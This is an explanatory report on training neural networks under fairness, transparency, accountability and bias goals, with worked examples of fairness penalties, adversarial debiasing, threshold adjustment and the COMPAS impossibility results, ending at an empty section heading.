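# Fairness, accountability, transparency and unbiasedness as training goals for deep neural networks, and their conflicts with accuracy

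## How a neural network is trained, and what the four further goals ask of it

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input (a photograph, a loan application, a sentence) into an output (a name, a probability of default, the next word) by passing numbers through many layers of simple units. Engineers normally train one to make as few errors as possible on recorded examples. Over the past decade or so, researchers and governments have come to want four more things: that the program treat groups of people fairly, that somebody answer for what it does, that people can see how it works, and that it be free of bias. Any of these can conflict with accuracy. How often they do has long been disputed, and much of the dispute depends on how people define the terms.

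### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

Each unit in a network takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, write the output of unit i as

a_i = ReLU(Σ_j w_ij a_j + b_i)

where the a_j are the outputs of the previous layer, the w_ij are the weights, b_i is the constant, and ReLU replaces any negative total with zero. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them. Write θ for all the parameters together and f_θ(x) for the output on input x. Changing θ changes what the network does, and training is a search for a good θ.

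The search needs a measure of how bad a given θ is. The training data hold n past cases, each with an input x_i and a recorded label y_i, the answer stored in the data: repaid or defaulted, dog or bear. A loss function ℓ gives a number for how far an output lies from the label, and the training loss is the average of those numbers:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Nobody can solve for the best θ of a deep network directly, so training starts with small random parameters and improves them step by step, as *Learning to Play* (2026) describes. At each step the computer calculates the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little the opposite way: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the usual shortcut of estimating the gradient from a small random batch of cases at each step. For this method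 to work, the loss must change smoothly with θ. The number of wrong answers would not work as a loss, because a tiny change in θ usually leaves every answer unchanged.

This loop adjusts the network only to reduce L. An engineer who also wants the network to be fair has to include fairness in the loss, constrain the search, change the data, or apply a correction after training.

A low training loss also doesn't show that a network will do well on new cases. The textbook chapter *Generalization* compares a student who memorises the answers to past exams with one who learns patterns. The first gets 100% on repeated questions but may freeze on a new one, while the second gets about 90% on either. Deep networks can memorise even randomly assigned labels, so engineers judge them on test data, which are cases held back from training. A network can also be fair on its training data but unfair to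 new people.

### What accuracy measures

Accuracy, P(Ŷ = Y), is the share of cases in which the network's decision Ŷ matches the recorded label Y.

The label Y is what somebody recorded, which may differ from what the model is meant to predict. A tool that courts use to predict reoffending learns from arrest records, since no one has a record of every offence. A person who reoffends but is not arrested is therefore labelled negative. If police patrol one district more heavily than another, the labels will differ between the districts even if people behave the same way in both. The textbook chapter *Classification* warns that many target variables reflect existing injustice in this way, and that where people cannot agree on an adequate target, it may be right to drop this kind of training.

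Accuracy is also an average, so a high figure can hide serious failures. A program that predicts "no fatal accident" for every driver will be right almost every time but is useless. High accuracy can also hide poor results for small groups of people. Suppose native speakers make up 95% of a speech recogniser's users, and it gets 98% of their words right but only 60% of everyone else's. Its overall accuracy is 96.1%. Raising the smaller group's accuracy from 60% to 80%, a large improvement for the people in it, adds one point to that figure, the same as raising the majority's from 98% to just over 99%.

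Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, named this effect representation disparity. If group k makes up a share α_k of the users and has average loss R_k(θ), the overall loss is Σ_k α_k R_k(θ), so training weights each group's loss by the group's size. They proposed controlling the worst-group loss, max_k R_k(θ), instead. They also found that the disparity can grow on its own. In their simulation, two groups began equal in size and almost equally well served, and users quit at a rate proportional to the errors they encountered. When one group became slightly smaller by chance, retraining favoured the larger one, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from the smaller group remained.

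The effect is easy to find in practice. *Fairness in Deep Learning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2019) cites tests of three systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, in which the error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Language models are also affected. Their "label" is the next word of a text, not a human judgement, but *Position* (2024) points out that their training still averages a loss over examples, and an average that overweights majority groups represents the others poorly.

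### Three definitions of fairness

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, missed positives and false positives. The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of recorded positives that the network classifies as positive. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of recorded negatives that it classifies as positive. A false positive may be a loan to someone who will default or a police match to the wrong face, so whether it does harm depends on the task.

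British police have had the second problem. Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that the National Physical Laboratory tested the face-search tool for the Police National Database and found a false positive identification rate of 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Those rates are for one of the tool's lower settings, and a report in the AI Incident Database says the Home Office has since bought an algorithm which it says has no statistically significant bias. The conflict between goals is clearer in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, where Wilding and Boffey report that forces pressed to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

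The definitions of fairness are easier to compare using an invented population of loan applicants, with 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. In the records, 500 people in A and 200 in B have a positive label, meaning that they repay. The base rate, the share of a group whose label is positive, is therefore 50% in A and 20% in B. G denotes a person's group.

**Demographic parity** requires the same rate of positive decisions in each group:

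P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

A lender who approves 350 people from each group satisfies it. The formula doesn't use Y, which is useful when the labels are doubtful. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections. A lender could choose carefully in A and carelessly in B and still pass, as long as the percentages match. A perfect predictor would also fail, because it would approve exactly the people who repay, 500 in one group and 200 in the other.

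**Equalised odds**, the alternative that Hardt and his co-authors put forward, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

A lender might have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. In A, it approves 400 of the 500 people who repay and 50 of the 500 who do not. In B, it approves 160 of 200 and 80 of 800. Equalised odds holds because the error rates match, but demographic parity fails badly because the lender approves 450 of 1,000 people in A and 240 of 1,000 in B. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds. However, equalised odds depends on the recorded outcomes Y, so if the records are unjust, equal error rates are very weak evidence that the lender is fair.

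**Calibration** concerns scores, before anyone turns them into decisions. For every score r, the same share of people with that score must turn out positive in each group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B)

A stricter version also requires that share to equal r, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay, whichever group they come from. Ordinary training often produces calibration even when it isn't an explicit goal. *Classification* gives the example of an income predictor built on US census data, whose scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. But calibration is a weak protection, because a lender could be perfectly calibrated by giving everyone in A a score of 0.5 and everyone in B a score of 0.2, using no information about applicants except their group.

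A network generally cannot meet all of these fairness criteria at once. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that calibration is incompatible with a version of equalised odds for scores unless base rates are equal across groups or prediction is perfect. Deleting the column that records each person's group doesn't help much either, because postcodes and surnames can indicate race, and a network can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye specialists cannot do.

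### Transparency, accountability and the senses of "bias"

*Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) defines transparency as disclosing what kind of algorithm a system uses, which data it learned from, how the training went and how well it performs. Developers often use the same word for explainability, an account of how the system got from a particular input to a particular output. Disclosure is something an organisation does, so only explainability gives a training goal, which is a network whose workings people can follow.

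Accountability means that identifiable people or organisations are responsible for each part of a system and have to answer for the results. Sanderson and his co-authors left it out of their catalogue of trade-offs, partly because it is hard to quantify. This is a serious obstacle for training, because gradient descent works by reducing a number.

Unbiasedness is harder to define, because "bias" has several unrelated meanings. The constants b_i in a network are called biases, and that use is harmless. In statistics, bias is systematic error, which makes an estimate too high or too low on average. Training error, for example, is a biased estimate of the error on new cases because it tends to be too low.

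Bias can also mean reliance on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no reliable link to it. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a network may learn to detect grass instead of cows. A third meaning is social stereotype. Du and colleagues describe an image classifier whose confidence that a picture showed a doctor rose sharply when the features it associated with women were absent, and text systems that gave higher scores for anger, fear and sadness to sentences containing common African American first names. Finally, bias can mean political slant, as when a language model's answers lean towards one party or ideology.

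A network that reproduces its records with no systematic error also reproduces any stereotypes in them. In this report, unbiasedness means freedom from shortcuts, stereotypes and slant. Many writers define fairness as the absence of bias, but the two differ. Fairness concerns how results compare across groups, whereas unbiasedness concerns what the output depends on. A lender that approves 350 people from each group achieves demographic parity, but it is still biased if it chooses them by surname.

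### How the goals came together

The grouping dates from *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (FAT/ML), a workshop that Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised in December 2014 at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. They were responding to a White House review of big data from earlier that year, which had warned of unintentional discrimination and opaque decision-making. Their first question to researchers was already about the conflict with accuracy: "How can we achieve high classification accuracy while eliminating discriminatory biases?"

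The workshops led to a full conference, FAT*, which first met in New York in February 2018. The asterisk is a wildcard that covers FAT/ML and its sister workshops, as Benthall explains in *Critical reflections on FAT* 2018*. One of the two best-paper awards that year went to Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson for a paper on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy (FAccT, 2018). The conference became ACM FAccT in 2020.

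The three goals in the FAccT conference's name, fairness, accountability and transparency, have never had equal attention. The name has never included unbiasedness. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) sorted the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 and found that 69% dealt with fairness, 26% with transparency and 26% with accountability. Most of the fairness papers were about gaps in outcomes between groups, the part of the subject that is easiest to express as a formula.

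### The Pareto frontier

Every model that an engineer could train can be plotted on a chart with accuracy on the vertical axis and the gap between groups on the horizontal axis. Many of these models are inferior because some other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier, the set of models on which no goal can be improved without making another worse.

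In the loan example, a perfect predictor approves 500 people in A and 200 in B, with 100% accuracy and a gap in approval rates of 30 percentage points. The lender can narrow that gap only by refusing people in A who would repay or approving people in B who would not, and each such error narrows it by 0.1 percentage points. Closing it completely takes 300 errors among 2,000 people, which lowers accuracy to 85%. The frontier is the straight line between those two results. If the lender measures the gap by equalised odds instead, the perfect predictor has no gap, so the frontier is a single point.

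Real networks start well short of perfect prediction, and many of them lie below the frontier. An engineer may be able to improve both the fairness and the accuracy of such a network, but this does not rule out a trade-off once the network reaches the frontier. The position of the frontier also depends on the records. If some of the 800 recorded negatives in group B would in fact have repaid, measuring the same models against the true outcomes would put them in different places on the chart.

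## How fairness is written into the training objective

To train a network for fairness, an engineer has to express fairness as a number that gradient descent can lower, and researchers have found several ways to do this. The main alternative is to train the network as usual and adjust its decisions afterwards.

### A penalty on the gap

The simplest method adds a fairness penalty to the training loss:

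L_λ(θ) = L(θ) + λ · D(θ)

Here D measures the gap between groups, and λ is a weight the engineer chooses. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, and a larger λ penalizes the gap more heavily.

Engineers set D to a smooth stand-in for the true gap in approval rates or error rates, because gradient descent cannot use the gap itself. A decision changes only when the network's probability crosses a threshold, usually 0.5, and a small change in θ rarely pushes one across, so the gap usually stays the same. A count of wrong answers is unusable for the same reason. To equalise accuracy, *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) penalised the difference between the two groups' average losses. For demographic parity, a natural stand-in is the difference between the groups' average probabilities.

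An example with four invented loan applicants shows the effect. Each applicant has one feature x, which is 1 for a rich postcode and −1 for a poor one. The network has a single weight w and predicts that an applicant will repay with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). The two applicants in group A live in the rich postcode, and both repaid. The two in group B live in the poor postcode, and one of them repaid. If w is currently 0.405, the predicted probability of repayment is about 0.6 for each person in A and 0.4 for each person in B.

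The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. This loss is 0.511 for three of the applicants and 0.916 for the person in B who repaid, an average of 0.612. The gap in average probabilities is 0.2, so the penalised loss is 0.612 + 0.2λ.

For the gradient, the slope of each applicant's loss is (p − y)x, which comes to −0.4 for three of them and +0.6 for the fourth, or −0.15 on average. Raising w also widens the gap, at a rate of 0.48. The gradient of the penalised loss is therefore −0.15 + 0.48λ, and one step of size 1 has these results:

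| λ | Gradient | New w | New gap in probabilities | New unpenalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 | 0.555 | 0.27 | 0.592 |
| 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.507 | 0.25 | 0.598 |
| 0.3125 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.20 | 0.612 |
| 1 | +0.33 | 0.075 | 0.04 | 0.675 |

Training relies more on the postcode below 0.3125 and less above it, but the decisions are the same in every row. As long as w is above zero, the network approves both people in A and refuses both in B, so the true gap in approval rates stays at 100 percentage points while the stand-in falls almost to zero.

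A stand-in can also measure the wrong thing. For equalised odds, Cherepanova and colleagues took a penalty from earlier work whose false positive part is

| Σ_A p_i(1 − y_i) / n_A − Σ_B p_i(1 − y_i) / n_B |

where n_A and n_B are the sizes of the whole groups. A false positive rate divides by the number of recorded negatives instead. The lender that satisfied equalised odds earlier had 50 false positives among 1,000 people in A and 80 among 1,000 in B, so this term would charge it 0.03. When base rates differ, a penalty in this form pulls the network away from the goal it is supposed to serve.

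### Matching the whole distribution of scores

Two groups can have the same average score and still receive very different decisions. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Both averages are 0.5, but a lender with a threshold of 0.6 approves nobody in A and half of B.

A method called MinDiff compares the full distributions. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, built its penalty from a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a measure of how similar two scores are,

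k(s, s′) = exp(−(s − s′)² / l²)

which is 1 for identical scores and close to 0 for distant ones. The width l sets how near two scores must be to count as similar. The penalty is then

MMD = (average k within A) − 2 · (average k between A and B) + (average k within B)

If the groups have the same distribution, the terms cancel. In the example, with l = 0.1, the average similarity is 1 within A, 0.5 within B and almost 0 between them, so the penalty is 1.5 even though the average scores are equal. Prost and colleagues applied the penalty only to recorded negatives, which pushes the groups' false positive rates closer together. Applying it to everyone would push the model towards demographic parity.

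They tested it on the Adult data set, US census records of more than 40,000 people, where the task is to predict who earns over $50,000. A small network without any penalty was 84.5% accurate, but its false positive rates for men and women differed by 12 percentage points. An older penalty, on the correlation between score and group, could reduce the gap to 2 points, but accuracy then fell to about 65%. MMD reduced the gap to below 1 point with accuracy above 83%. Most of the accuracy lost under the older penalty was therefore due to correlation being a poor stand-in for fairness.

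The gains were more modest on a live Google classifier, where the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's under the correlation penalty and 2.82 times under MMD, with no loss on the main task. MinDiff remains in use. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025), which deals with closed language models, trains classifiers with it and, for more than two groups, matches each group's scores to the overall distribution. However, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, found that the penalty stops having any effect once a large network fits its training data perfectly.

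### A limit on the gap, enforced by a multiplier

With a penalty, the engineer picks λ and finds out afterwards how large a gap remains. An engineer who has to meet a fixed limit ε would rather name the gap and let training find λ. The problem becomes: minimise L(θ) subject to D(θ) ≤ ε. The standard technique combines the two parts in one expression, the Lagrangian,

L(θ) + λ(D(θ) − ε)

and alternates between two updates. One lowers the expression by changing θ. The other changes the multiplier:

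λ ← max(0, λ + η(D(θ) − ε))

While the gap exceeds the limit, λ rises each round, which gives fairness more weight. Once the gap is within the limit, λ falls again.

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, developed a version with guarantees. It keeps a separate multiplier for each inequality, such as "group A's approval rate exceeds the overall rate by at most ε", and uses these multipliers to adjust the penalty for each individual decision. Suppose two groups are the same size and the multipliers for "A's rate is too high" and "B's rate is too low" are both 0.1. A mistake carries a penalty of 1. Approving anyone in A adds 0.2 to the penalty, and approving anyone in B subtracts 0.2. For an applicant in A with probability p of repaying, the expected penalty is (1 − p) + 0.2 for approval and p for refusal, so approval has the lower penalty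 only if p is above 0.6. In B the cut-off is 0.4.

Any algorithm that can train on weighted examples can solve this problem. Setting the penalties during training requires knowing each person's group, but the finished classifier can work without that information. In that case, the penalties affect its predictions only through features that correlate with the group, such as postcode.

The method can handle demographic parity and equalised odds, but not calibration, because the set of people to compare would depend on the classifier's own scores. Its guarantee is also weaker for small groups, because the gap among new people can exceed the allowed limit by more when a group has fewer training examples. In tests with logistic regression and decision trees on four data sets, Agarwal and colleagues found that nearly all the methods they tried could remove much of the disparity with little effect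 on accuracy, except on a Dutch census data set, where errors rose the most.

The guarantee holds only if the learner finds the best classifier at every round, which nobody can do for a deep network. Chen, Wang and Kolar (2020), in *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints*, replaced that step with gradient descent and proved that, for sufficiently wide two-layer networks, the result comes close to the best solution the constraints allow. They also pointed out that only the update of θ needs a smooth substitute for the actual decisions, so the multiplier can be updated from the decisions themselves. With the four loan applicants, the multiplier would keep rising even as the gap in probabilities shrank, because the gap in approvals would still be 100 points.

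### A second network that predicts the group

Demographic parity requires that the network's output carry no information about a person's group. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, turned this requirement into a training method. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the group from the main network's output, and the main network learns to make that prediction fail. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives the recorded label, so its predictions improve only if the output contains information about the group that the label does not.

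If L_adv is the adversary's loss, the main network moves its parameters against

∇L − proj(∇L) − λ∇L_adv

where proj(∇L) is the part of ∇L that lies along ∇L_adv. Subtracting it removes any movement that would help the adversary by accident, and the last term moves the parameters in the direction that makes the adversary worse.

On the Adult data, this brought a simple model close to equalised odds and lowered its accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%. The false positive rate rose from 2.5% to 6.5% for women and fell from 9.2% to 7.0% for men. The share of high earners the model missed fell from 44.9% to 44.6% for women and rose from 36.7% to 43.5% for men. These miss rates converged almost entirely because the model got worse at identifying high-earning men, missing 222 more of them and two fewer high-earning women.

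This kind of training is also sensitive to its settings. Zhang and colleagues found that the model tended to settle closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds until they increased λ gradually during training, and that poor settings could make training diverge.

An adversary can read the network's inner layers instead. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, had in mind an organisation that passes on processed data to others and cannot control what they build with it. One part of the network, the encoder, turns each person's data into a list of numbers, Z. A classifier predicts the label from Z, a decoder reconstructs the original data, and an adversary predicts the group. The encoder, classifier and decoder minimise

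a · (classification loss) + b · (reconstruction loss) + c · (adversary's score)

while the adversary maximises its score. The weights a, b and c set the balance between the aims.

Madras and colleagues proved that the score of the best possible adversary is at least as large as the demographic parity gap of any yes-or-no classifier built on Z. The proof treats the classifier itself as an adversary. Suppose a lender approves 45% of group A and 24% of group B. Guessing "A" for everyone approved and "B" for everyone refused is right for 45% of A and 76% of B. The adversary's score is the sum of those two rates minus 1, or 0.21, which equals the gap in approval rates. The best adversary scores at least as high, so if its score is close to zero, no later user of Z can produce a large gap, even on purpose. This guarantee depends on having the best possible adversary, and a low score from the one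 engineers trained may only show that it was weak.

### Minimising the worst-group loss

Penalties, limits and adversaries all act on differences between groups, and a network can reduce a difference by serving the better-served group worse. An objective based on the worst-group loss does not reward that directly:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here L_g is the average loss in group g. In the version that Cherepanova and colleagues used, each step lowers the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed that this also protects against later changes in the groups' proportions, because the average loss cannot exceed the worst group's loss. They used the method mainly to stop networks from relying on shortcuts.

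A network that does well on a small group's few training examples may still fail on new people from that group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed minimising the largest value of L_g + C/√n_g across groups, where L_g is the training loss on group g, n_g is the number of examples from that group, and C is a constant that the engineer tunes. The added term is larger for smaller groups, so they get priority before testing shows a problem.

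The better-served group can still end up with worse predictions. Among the four applicants, A's average loss is 0.511 and B's is 0.714, so training tries to reduce B's. Since half of B repaid, B's loss is lowest when w is zero and every applicant gets 0.5. Both groups then have a loss of 0.693, which is 0.021 lower for B but 0.182 higher for A. This happens because both groups share a single weight. A network that could score the groups separately would improve B's predictions without making A's worse.

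### Separate thresholds after training

Hardt and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group without retraining the network. This needs only summary data on scores, groups and outcomes, but the decision-maker must know each person's group when making the decision, a requirement that the training methods can avoid.

One fixed threshold per group is enough for equal opportunity, a weaker form of equalised odds that requires only equal true positive rates. The lender chooses a target rate and adjusts each group's threshold to reach it. Full equalised odds is harder, because the false positive rates must match as well. If scores predict repayment better in A than in B, there may be no useful pair of thresholds that gives both groups the same two rates. The lender then has to approve everyone in A above an upper threshold, nobody below a lower one and a random share of those in between.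 In effect, this discards some of the information in A's scores, so that decisions about A become as poor as those about B.

Hardt and his co-authors estimated how much profit a lender would lose under different fairness rules, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 with race as the protected trait. They assumed the lender makes money on anyone with at most an 18% chance of defaulting. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. To make the differences easier to see, they counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is much more common than a default on one new loan. The figures are therefore better as a ranking than as a forecast.

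How much accuracy engineers lose by adjusting thresholds instead of training for fairness depends on the original scores. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the scores are close to the best possible predictions, the adjusted decisions are close to the best possible fair decisions, but real scores may be much worse. When Agarwal and colleagues compared the methods, adjusting thresholds removed almost all of the disparity but sometimes produced more errors than their own method at the same level of fairness. Engineers can also combine the two approaches. Veldanda and colleagues trained with MinDiff, then chose thresholds on separate data to bring the remaining gap under a fixed limit.

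### Tracing the frontier

An engineer who doesn't know in advance how much accuracy to give up can train a series of models with different values of λ and plot the results. For the four applicants, full training at λ = 0 gives a gap in probabilities of 0.50 and a loss of 0.562. At λ = 0.25 the gap is 0.27 and the loss 0.593, and at λ = 0.5 the gap is zero and the loss 0.693. Closing the second half of the gap raises the loss about three times as much as closing the first half. Real training runs vary by chance, so Prost and colleagues averaged twenty runs for each value of λ.

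This procedure can miss parts of the frontier. For the 2,000 loan applicants described earlier, the frontier for demographic parity was a straight line from the perfect predictor, with a gap of 30 percentage points, to an equal-rate lender with 85% accuracy. Each deliberate error adds 0.0005 to the error rate and takes 0.001 off the gap. If λ is below 0.5, each error raises the weighted sum, so minimizing the sum selects the perfect predictor. If λ is above 0.5, each error lowers the sum, so minimizing it selects the equal-rate lender, which makes 300 errors. At exactly 0.5, every point on the line has the same sum, so a lender who wants a gap of 10 points cannot single it out by changing λ.

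A dent in the frontier causes a similar problem. Minimising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight ruler across the chart until it touches the set of possible models. The ruler touches the edges of the dent before it can reach the bottom, so no choice of weights finds the models there.

Randomisation fills these holes. A lender who uses the perfect predictor for a random third of applicants and the equal-rate predictor for the rest gets a gap of 10 points at 90% accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let their method return a random mixture of classifiers, but two identical applicants may then get different answers. The researchers also tried choosing a single classifier from a grid of multipliers. This sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but did about as well as the mixture on test data. With four groups, the grid would need three dimensions for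 demographic parity and six for equalised odds, which they considered impractical.

### Moving along the frontier without retraining

Training a new network for every value of λ takes a lot of computation, and an organisation may want to change the balance after release. One solution is to give the network λ as an extra input, so that the user can set it for each run. In 2024 Taufiq and colleagues applied this technique, known as YOTO, to fairness. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) states that such a network typically has to be about twice as wide to match networks trained separately for each setting.

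Sakata and Fukuchi instead combined special training with adjustable thresholds. For demographic parity between two groups, the most accurate rule approves a person in group A when their probability of a positive label exceeds

1/2 + t / (2α_A)

and a person in group B when it exceeds 1/2 − t / (2α_B), where α_A and α_B are the groups' shares of the population. One number, t, therefore controls the whole trade-off. With equal groups and t = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4, the same cut-offs that multipliers of 0.1 produced. To meet a new limit on the gap, a computer searches for the smallest adjustment t that satisfies it, without touching the network.

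An earlier method, FairBayes, applied this rule to ordinary networks. Sakata and Fukuchi also trained the network so that the thresholds would work better. Suppose strict parity puts A's threshold at 0.8. When the limit loosens slightly, the lender can approve people just below 0.8. Approving someone with a 79% chance of repaying, instead of refusing them, raises the expected number of correct decisions by 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58. For someone at 51%, the gain is only 0.02. Accuracy therefore recovers fastest if many of the people who could be approved or refused differently have scores near the strict-parity threshold. The method adds a term to the training loss that moves these people's scores towards that threshold, while a second term keeps the predictions accurate.

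They tested the method on two sets of face photographs, the Adult data and a set of criminal records. For each data set, they used one trained model at ten settings. They then measured how much area each method's models covered on the accuracy–fairness chart, where more is better. The new method covered more than FairBayes and YOTO on all four data sets, with 0.82 against 0.73 and 0.61 on one set of faces. On the Adult data, its lead over FairBayes, 0.80 against 0.79, was smaller than the variation between runs. FairBiNN, which retrains for every setting, covered more than the new method on two of the four data sets, though it also produced some much worse models.

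Sakata and Fukuchi motivate their work with the example of a language model whose operator faces stricter rules after release and cannot afford to retrain it. Their experiments are much smaller in scale. So far, the method handles only two groups and yes-or-no decisions, and it does not cover equalised odds.

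## The view that fairness costs accuracy and that accuracy should decide

Some researchers hold that making a classifier fair between groups usually makes it less accurate, and that accuracy should take priority when the two conflict. They rely on arithmetic that applies to every classifier, including neural networks, and on a moral claim about what equal treatment means. Much of their argument grew out of a dispute over a risk score used in American courts.

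### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with arrests over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest as reoffending. A positive prediction therefore counts against the defendant, unlike in the loan example, and a false positive is a defendant who scored 5 or more but whom the police did not arrest again.

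| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher scorers who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher score. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a higher score was about equally reliable for both races. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found the same for individual scores. Of the defendants who scored 7, 60% of the white ones and 61% of the black ones reoffended.

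ProPublica's data did contain a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that the way the journalists built the data set raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%. Correcting the mistake changes the share of higher scorers who reoffended but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

The two sides were measuring different things. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, and COMPAS predicted that about equally well for both races. ProPublica answered that a defendant who isn't going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway, and that this chance depended heavily on race.

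### Why the two measures conflict

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides. Her proof uses the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of positive predictions that are correct, along with the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR).

Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains Np positives, and the classifier finds a share 1 − FNR of them, so it makes Np(1 − FNR) correct positive predictions. Wrong positive predictions stand to correct ones in the ratio (1 − PPV) to PPV, so the number of false positives is Np(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the number of negatives, N(1 − p), gives the false positive rate:

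FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a lender has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups of the invented loan applicants. In group A, where 500 of 1,000 people repay, it approves 400 of them. Those 400 are 80% of its approvals, so it also approves 100 people who default, and its false positive rate is 100 out of 500, or 20%. In group B, where 200 of 1,000 people repay, it approves 160 of them and 40 people who default, so its false positive rate is 40 out of 800, or 5%.

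Equalising the error rates only moves the difference between groups to the repayment rates of approved applicants. The earlier lender that satisfied equalised odds approved 450 people in A, of whom 89% repaid, and 240 in B, of whom 67% repaid. Anyone who relied on its approvals would soon trust an approval in A more than one in B.

The base rates in Broward County were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for black defendants, so most of the gap ProPublica found would have remained.

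The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is the equivalent for scores. Its version of equalised odds requires the same average score in each group for people who turn out positive, and likewise for people who turn out negative. Call the average score of the negatives x and that of the positives y. Under strict calibration the scores in a group add up to the number of positives in it, so for the loan applicants

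0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 (group A)

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2 (group B)

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. The theorem also has an approximate form, in which the data must come closer to perfect prediction or equal base rates as the conditions come closer to holding exactly. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a human judge's.

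Demographic parity conflicts with both of the other criteria. Calibrated scores average 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B, so the averages cannot match. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same TPR and FPR, so if their base rates differ, their approval rates can match only when TPR equals FPR, which means the lender approves defaulters at the same rate as people who repay. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves a corresponding result for the features that a model learns. When base rates differ, removing all information about the group, both overall and within each outcome class, removes everything that predicts the outcome.

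These results do not apply in every setting. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds that the conflict for yes-or-no outcomes does not always arise when predicting quantities. It also cites Reich and Vijaykumar, who showed that calibrated scores can be compatible with equal error rates in the decisions later based on them. The proofs also take base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead lets people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule, and proves that a designer can then equalise both the error rates and the PPV.

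### The minimum cost of demographic parity

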